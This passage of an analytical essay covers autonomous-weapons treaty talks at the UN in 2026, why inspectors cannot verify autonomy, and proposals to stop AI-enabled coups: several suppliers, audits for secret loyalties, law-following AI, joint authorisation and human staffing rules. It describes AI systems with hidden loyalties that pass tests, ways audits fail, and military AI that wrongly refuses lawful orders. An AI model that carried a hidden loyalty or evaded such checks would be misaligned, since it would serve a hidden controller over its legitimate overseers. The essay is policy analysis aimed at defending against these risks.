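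A rule like this would protect civilians better than it would prevent the concentration of coercive power. Suppose that a treaty went further and made someone spend ten minutes on every attack. A force that carried out 1,000 attacks a day, the pace of the first day in Iran, would need

1,000 × 10 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 7

people at work at any time, since a day has 1,440 minutes. Three shifts would take about 21 people. Without such a rule the number could be smaller still. In one demonstration, a single operator controlled more than 200 autonomous drones, according to Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace.

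### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They gave an expert group from 2024 to 2026 to draft elements of an instrument, without settling whether it would be binding (CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, *Final report*, 2025). The group's chair told a later meeting that it had adopted its report on 4 September 2026 (United Nations transcript, 2026). Geo News described the agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons as a first step towards treaty talks (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

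A review conference that opened on 16 November was to decide the next step. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol, and that Guterres asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Most of the bargaining took place in private. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the central sentence changed.

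| When | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to restate existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
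| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", although the Convention's full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news reports agree on the result. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it binds them. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reports that the UN's draft final report approved the group's costs for 2027 and put the subject on the agenda of a 2028 meeting.

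The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", but also a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new task is slightly firmer than the old one, because the group must now write a whole instrument rather than just its elements. But an opponent can first block the text, and later block its legal status.

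### Votes and summits

No state can veto a resolution in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on weapons are not binding. In November 2025, 156 states voted in committee for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against it and China abstained, according to Vision of Humanity. On 1 December the full General Assembly adopted it by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Another resolution won 163 votes in autumn 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

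Support for a treaty is weaker than these majorities suggest. The 2025 resolution only asked the Convention's members to finish the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations", which does not commit any state to a ban. During the 2026 review conference, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. A year earlier, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), only 42 had said they were ready to negotiate from the existing draft elements.

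Voluntary declarations have also lost support. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed one on the responsible military use of AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. China, Israel, Russia and the United States all declined. China had endorsed the declaration at the first summit in 2023, so both leading AI powers have now declined to sign a nonbinding declaration after supporting an earlier one.

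Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must pursue them outside the Convention. States did this in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines after failing to reach consensus. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, but more than 160 countries did, and mines became much harder to use without international criticism. However, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all decided to leave in 2025 because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same problem sooner, since the states with the most advanced programmes would probably stay out from the start.

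### What the opponents say

Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said it was "premature to argue that the time has supposedly come" for restrictions or bans on autonomous weapons. Russia also says that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and that talks on them must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. At the UN in May 2023, a Russian diplomat said that many delegations gave priority to human control, but that "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different".

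States also disagree about where to negotiate. According to a 2023 United Nations record, a delegate who opposed a General Assembly resolution called the Convention's expert group "the only and best forum". A government that wants no treaty has an obvious reason to prefer that group, where it has a veto, but it can fairly argue that rules made without the main military powers would not restrain them.

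The United States favours a non-binding text. American diplomats have argued since at least 2018 that autonomy can spare civilians, for example through weapons that home in on targets more accurately or switch themselves off. Even the resolution that the United States voted against acknowledges that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. In September 2025 Hegseth promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", but he was describing the department's general attitude, not its reasons for opposing a treaty.

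Israel joined Russia and the United States in opposing the November talks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Israel has long held that existing law is sufficient.

The argument that existing law is sufficient is partly right, since the law already prohibits using a weapon in a town if it cannot tell a soldier from a child. But existing law does not specify how long an autonomous weapon may search for targets, or over how large an area, and a commander who sends one out for 12 hours knows much less about what it will attack than one who sends it out for 12 minutes. The argument that a ban is premature is harder to answer, because nobody can precisely define a weapon that is still developing. States nevertheless banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had used them widely, though that was an easier case because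 armies had other ways to disable an enemy.

China's position is harder to determine. It has expressed support for some kind of ban, but in papers for the expert group it has described the weapons it would prohibit as ones that nobody can switch off and that evolve by themselves. Few armies would want such weapons, so banning them would barely restrict China. Georgetown University researchers, whose work Hiebert summarises, suggest that China is automating its forces partly because its leaders distrust their generals. If so, a rule that kept more people in control would remove one of the benefits those leaders hope to gain from automation.

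### Why inspectors cannot see autonomy

Suppose a treaty bans autonomous drones but allows remotely operated ones. An inspector who wants to know which kind a drone is faces a problem at every step:

1. The inspector examines the aircraft. Both kinds can have the same camera, processor, radio and warhead.
2. The inspector asks to read the software. The owner has good reason to refuse, because the code reveals which targets the drone can recognise and perhaps how to fool it.
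3. If the owner agrees, the inspector can check what the drone is running that day. The owner can install something else the next morning.
4. The inspector watches the drone in combat. A strike looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose the target. Radio silence proves nothing, since some remotely operated drones trail a fibre-optic cable.
5. The inspector asks for records of the attack. The owner keeps those records and could have altered them.

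Some drones can become autonomous weapons during flight. Ukraine's Saker Scout can recognise 64 types of military equipment and continue an attack by itself after it loses contact with its operator, according to Vision of Humanity. Russia's V2U attack drones use Nvidia Jetson Orin chips to identify targets without an operator. Finding such a chip in a drone would not prove a violation, because civilian robots use them too.

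A state could also break the treaty very quickly. If 50 technicians each needed five minutes to install new software on a drone, they could convert 10,000 drones in

10,000 × 5 ÷ 50 = 1,000 minutes

or about 17 hours. Inspectors who visited every month would probably miss the change until the state had used the drones.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 avoided most of these difficulties. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Each side declared where its missiles were, and the other sent inspectors to count them and watch their destruction. Because the permitted number was zero, a single banned missile was evidence of cheating. Inspectors also kept watch outside a missile factory in each country for 13 years. The Soviet factory still made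 a permitted missile with a stage that resembled a stage of a banned missile, but the two had different dimensions, so inspectors could tell them apart with measurements and X-ray images. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure whether a person or software chooses a drone's target.

A state could seal its record of each attack with a cryptographic code, which would let an inspector detect later changes. But a sealed record cannot show whether the person who pressed the button had thought about the target, and a state could leave its unlawful attacks out of these records.

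A treaty can still be useful without inspections. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspections, and a state's own military lawyers and officers may enforce a rule that foreigners cannot check. This works best when cheating brings little advantage. But autonomy brings a large advantage where jamming cuts the link between drone and operator, and states that fear falling behind in AI already have strong reasons to cheat.

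### Limits on what inspectors can see

If inspectors cannot tell whether a weapon is autonomous, a treaty could instead restrict weapons that would be dangerous if they were autonomous. It would limit their numbers, range or targets regardless of the software they run.

Numerical limits would work best for large weapons, such as unmanned combat aircraft and ships, because satellites can see them and they take months to build. Such limits would be almost useless for small drones. Ukraine made nearly five million drones in 2025, so a 1% error in the count would hide about 50,000. Inspectors could track parts instead. China makes 90% to 98% of the permanent magnets in drone motors, and detailed records of magnet sales might reveal a secret build-up, but relying on them would give China much of the control over enforcing a treaty meant to restrain it.

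Range depends partly on fuel, battery and wing size, which inspectors can measure. A limit on range could protect distant cities while leaving armies free to defend their own borders. But a short-range drone can still hit a distant target if someone carries it close enough first. In June 2025 Ukraine hid small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers at their bases. States can also disagree about a weapon's range even when a treaty sets an exact limit. The United States accused Russia of testing a missile beyond the 500-kilometre limit in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

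Compliance with a limit on target types, such as the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, is harder to check in advance. Warheads offer some evidence, since armour-piercing ones differ from those that scatter fragments, but either kind can kill a person. Investigators would usually have to work from what was left after an attack. They could tell that a drone had hit a group of people far from any vehicle, but often not whether an operator had chosen them as the target. They would also have too many attacks to examine, as Vision of Humanity reports more than 42,000 drone strike events in 2025, or about 115 a day.

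A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would do more than limits on numbers or range to prevent a leader from ruling by force with few followers, because machines that can attack only tanks and ships are little use for clearing a parliament or a square. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons does not apply to riots and similar disturbances inside a country, so a ban adopted under it would not stop a government from using weapons that target people against a crowd at home.

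## Dividing control over military AI

Treaties on weapons do little to limit what a government does to its own people, so protection against a leader with a robot army has to come mainly from inside the country. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide control of automated force so that no one person or supplier can use it alone. Many of these proposals appear in the 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Davidson and colleagues. Each one blocks a different route to power, so a country that adopted only one would leave others open.

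| Proposal | Route it blocks | Who would have to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent suppliers | One company's hidden control of the whole force | Armed forces, when they buy |
| Audits for secret loyalties | A hidden loyalty in any company's AI | AI companies, or governments as a condition of purchase |
| Shared access to powerful AI | A few people's exclusive use of it | AI companies and governments |
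| Rules against misuse | AI that helps to plan or carry out a coup | AI companies, and governments in their contracts |
| Law-following AI | Machines that obey a leader's illegal orders | Legislatures, armed forces and AI companies |
| Joint authorisation | One commander's control of a large force | Legislatures or armed forces |
| Minimum staffing at home | Rule by machines, without soldiers or police | Legislatures |

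### Several suppliers

If one company's AI ran every drone in an army, anyone who had hidden a loyalty in that AI could control them all. Davidson and colleagues therefore want armed forces to buy autonomous systems from several makers. Those makers would also have to use AI from different developers to design and pilot the machines, or one developer could still compromise the whole force.

How much this helps depends on what the uncompromised machines do. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of having hidden a loyalty in its AI, independently of the others. With five developers, the chance that at least one has done so is

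1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or 23%, compared with 5% for a single developer. A disloyal developer would control only a fifth of the force, which is a great improvement if the other machines resist. But a tenth of the force may be enough for a coup if the rest stands aside, so five developers whose machines ignore one another could make a coup more likely.

To get round this, Davidson suggested on AXRP that one company's AI should control each robot and another company's AI should be able to shut it down. If each AI independently had a 5% chance of a hidden loyalty, the chance that both did would be 0.25%. The two companies' systems could also inspect each other. The robots would be somewhat less reliable, since a fault or a hacker in either system could stop them.

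The Pentagon has adopted the simpler half of this idea, which is to use several AI suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX to deploy their AI on its classified networks, and it added Oracle within hours, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The eight companies are not independent of one another, since Nvidia makes chips that most of the others use and OpenAI rents computing power from several of them. President Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security then made "multiple vendors" official policy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies had 120 days to change their procurement accordingly. The purpose was to adopt new models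 quickly, and using several models does not by itself make them check one another.

Having several suppliers of military AI protects a government from any one of them, but it doesn't protect the country from the government itself. The president still decides who commands the machines, and a supplier's refusal matters less when others can replace it. The memorandum weakens suppliers further. Without the government's approval, a company may not disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. MeriTalk writes that agencies may end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, while Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, say agencies must do so.

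A company that could switch off an army would have coercive power of its own, which is a good reason for the ban on disabling systems. But the ban takes that power from the suppliers and leaves it with the president.

### Audits, shared access and rules against misuse

An audit for secret loyalties checks whether a developer has built undeclared aims into an AI system. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to see the training data and code as well as the finished system, because a system with a hidden aim can still behave well in tests. A company unwilling to give outsiders that much access could have its own staff do the fullest audit, but those staff answer to the executives who are best placed to insert a secret loyalty.

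An audit can fail because the developer knows more about hiding a loyalty than the auditor does about finding it. The auditor's own AI tools may share the loyalty if they come from the same company, and a clean result does not cover later updates. An audit also cannot prevent a loyalty that is openly specified. If a government orders robots that put the president's commands first, an audit will only confirm that they work as specified.

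Sharing access to AI is meant to prevent a different danger, that a few executives or officials will have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's. Davidson and colleagues recommend different access for different abilities. They would usually make AI that excels at political strategy available to everyone or, if that is too dangerous, at least to all parties in the legislature. They would give hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems. They would not share weapons design widely, but would have several government bodies supervise it. Anthropic also put defenders first in April 2026, when it initially offered its new model, Mythos, mainly to technology and security companies and the maintainers of critical software, for defensive use.

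Access to the same model does not give everyone the same power. If a president's office can run a million copies of a model and a parliamentary committee can afford 100, the office has 10,000 times as much AI labour. Sharing access also adds risk, because each new user could leak or misuse the system.

Rules against misuse would appear both in the documents that describe how a developer trains its model to behave and in the developer's contracts with governments. The model would have to refuse to help with a coup, bypass the company's security or insert a secret loyalty. Such rules are hard to apply because many steps towards a coup look innocent. For example, a request to find flaws in a military network could come from someone who wants to repair them. Davidson and colleagues would therefore have companies record how people use powerful models and later review the records for patterns,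 which could reveal a plot that isn't apparent from any single request.

In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues argued that a government could not change a supplier's terms of service on its own. But ten months later the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, which showed that a government can get around the terms by dropping the supplier. Davidson and colleagues also argued that a safeguard is worth having even if a leader can remove it, because many leaders would seize power only if the chance came to them, and might not start a public fight to create one.

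### AI that refuses illegal orders

A soldier has a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the commander-in-chief. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar duty for AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on a computer as a person would. Such an agent would be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. The paper contrasts this agent with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might harm the person it works for.

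In one scenario, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military hacking agents to assassinate the opponent. The agents take control of the rival's self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and make the attack look like the work of foreign hackers. A henchman would obey if it expected the president to get away with the crime, but a law-following agent would refuse because the order is illegal.

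Many legal scholars once dismissed such ideas because they assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so developers can train them to obey the law in general. They would start with the constitution and the most important criminal laws and leave out minor regulations. An agency would have to show that an AI agent follows the law before using it in a sensitive government role. Punishment afterwards is a weak deterrent in such roles because officials and the state are immune from many lawsuits.

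Leading AI companies have already adopted part of the proposal voluntarily by telling their agents to follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues want a legal requirement because the companies could change those instructions.

The Pentagon should find this kind of refusal easier to accept than Anthropic's two restrictions, because a system that refuses only illegal orders still does everything an "any lawful use" contract permits. But the system could refuse an order that the Pentagon considers lawful.

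### Disputed law and the speed of battle

The dispute over the National Guard deployment in Chicago shows how hard that question can be. A robot ordered to deploy would have had to decide at once, but the Supreme Court took more than two months to rule, and three justices dissented.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI system could judge whether an order is legal by predicting how a court would rule. It would have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge or obtaining a pardon, since neither makes an act legal. Davidson added on the AXRP podcast that it should assume the judges act in good faith. Otherwise, a Supreme Court that had joined a plot could make the AI systems join too. Prediction is less useful for the many rules on presidents that never reach a court.

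A simpler answer is for machines to refuse only clearly illegal orders and leave the doubtful ones to people. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the forecast *AI 2027*, which suggests that military AI could stay out of a genuine constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. That would work only if enough human soldiers remained and every machine stayed out, because a plotter with a few loyal machines would benefit if the rest did nothing.

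In battle, mistakenly refusing to attack can be as deadly as attacking the wrong target. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, warn that a weapon that refuses to attack a lawful target by mistake could endanger the soldiers relying on it.

Rare crimes make the problem worse. Suppose that one order in 1,000 is illegal, and that a system refuses 99% of illegal orders but also 1% of lawful ones. Out of 1,000 orders, it will probably refuse the illegal one, along with

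999 × 0.01 ≈ 10

lawful ones. About ten refusals in eleven would then be mistakes, and commanders would soon demand a way to override the system. Now suppose that it refuses only clear cases. It catches 80% of illegal orders but wrongly refuses just one lawful order in 10,000. About eight refusals in nine would then be justified, so commanders would have much better reason to take each one seriously.

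The standard could also differ between wars and operations at home. A drone defending a convoy may have seconds to act, but a robot sent to clear a parliament can usually wait for a judge to review the order. The delay does little harm if the order is lawful, and may stop a coup if it is not.

### Who writes the legal standard

An American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If military AI systems are designed to follow these interpretations, a president can declare an order legal before giving it. If they are designed to disregard them, their designers or the courts have power over the armed forces that the president may claim as commander-in-chief. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require the second design.

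Letting courts make the final decision also concentrates power, because a single district judge could change the behaviour of every machine at once. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, hear such disputes first. This would prevent a president from choosing the judges for a particular case and reduce the influence of one judge's unusual views.

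An AI that interprets the law perfectly might still cause harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an act that is harmless when a person does it can be harmful when AI does it at superhuman speed or scale. For example, unless Congress had forbidden it, a law-following system could search millions of lawfully held records to build files on a president's critics.

AI that follows the law too strictly could also block beneficial change. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out to Davidson that the United States began with an illegal act of secession. Davidson agreed that machines that strictly follow today's law could lock in too much, and that armies will have to decide in advance what their machines do if part of a country breaks away. The danger is greater in a dictatorship, because the dictator writes the laws that the machines follow. Law-following AI therefore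 protects a country with independent courts and a working legislature much better than one that has already lost them.

### Several approvals for one order

Davidson and colleagues suggest two ways to stop one person from commanding a large automated force. One is to give each junior officer control of a small group of machines. If 100 officers each controlled 100 drones, a leader would need all 100 officers to cooperate to use all 10,000 drones, and refusal could spread among them. The other is joint authorisation, under which a single large force acts only when several officials approve the order. A court could also have a chance to veto the order.

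Suppose that five officials must consider an unlawful order, and that each would wrongly approve it with probability 10%, independently of the others. If three approvals are enough, the chance that the order passes is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one official decided alone. The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five approvals.

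If one leader appoints all five and they always vote alike, the risk returns to 10%. It is also 10% if only three vote together, because three can pass the order by themselves. With a bloc of two, the risk is about 2.8%. If the leader chose officials for their willingness to approve anything, the risk would be much higher than 10%. The officials should therefore owe their jobs to different institutions, such as the presidency, the legislature and the courts.

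Requiring more approvals makes an unlawful order less likely to pass, but it can also block a lawful one. Officials sometimes misjudge the facts or can't be reached in time, so suppose each one would approve a lawful order with probability 95%.

| Approvals required | Unlawful order passes | Legitimate order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

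If all five had to agree, almost a quarter of legitimate orders would fail, and an enemy could paralyse the force by killing one official or jamming that official's communications. Four approvals look like a good compromise in this example, but the best number depends on the order. Davidson and colleagues would require more people to approve larger changes to a force's objectives. A government could let one officer shoot down an incoming missile but require several people to approve sending armed machines into the capital.

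Armed forces already use weaker versions of joint authorisation. American missile crews follow a two-person rule, so no single officer can launch a missile, but the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons requires three officials to agree at each of two stages. However, they approve the weapon rather than each use of it, and the president can dismiss them all.

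Davidson and colleagues also want autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's judgement. The switch could stop a coup by the machines' supplier, but a coup plotter could use it to disable every machine that might resist. Using it should therefore also require several people to agree.

### Keeping people in forces used at home

A legislature could also require that enough people take part in any use of force inside the country. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest banning autonomous weapons from firing on citizens. Such weapons could still fight foreign invaders or hostile AI at home, but only human soldiers could put down a human uprising. A leader who wanted to crush protests would then need willing soldiers, as the Chinese leadership did in 1989.

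A minimum staffing rule would be less absolute. For example, it could let each officer supervise at most ten armed machines, so a force of 1,000 machines would need 100 officers on duty. Auditors could check this by counting officers and machines, which would be easier than determining whether a person or a program had chosen a target. The rule would also have to cover police and intelligence agencies, or a leader could use whichever force had no limit.

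Requiring a set number of officers is not enough if the machines can work without them. A leader could declare an emergency, send the officers home and keep using the machines. To prevent this, the machines would need locks that only the officers could open, and no central office should have a spare key. A leader could still fill the posts with supporters, since it is much easier to find 100 loyal officers than 10,000. Davidson's exception for foreign invaders is another weakness, because a government can call protesters foreign agents.

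The main argument against keeping people is that they sometimes kill out of fear, whereas a robot can wait while someone throws stones at it. A country that bars armed robots from its streets may therefore suffer some deaths that machines would have avoided. It could reduce the number of these deaths by letting police use unarmed robots to search buildings or carry away bombs, and by applying the staffing rule only to machines that can injure or detain people.

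Two recent American proposals are similar to this idea but set no minimum number of people. *ARI's Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from a Washington advocacy group, asks Congress to require human involvement in decisions to use lethal force and argues that this would preserve military effectiveness. A bill by Senator Gillibrand would let AI support but not replace human judgement in decisions on matters including lethal targeting, nuclear targeting and surveillance of Americans, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026).

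One officer could approve 1,000 strikes, so requiring a person in each decision does not ensure that a force needs many people. A legislature could instead set a minimum number of people for the force. It could do so now without rehiring anyone, because no country has yet replaced its infantry or police with machines.
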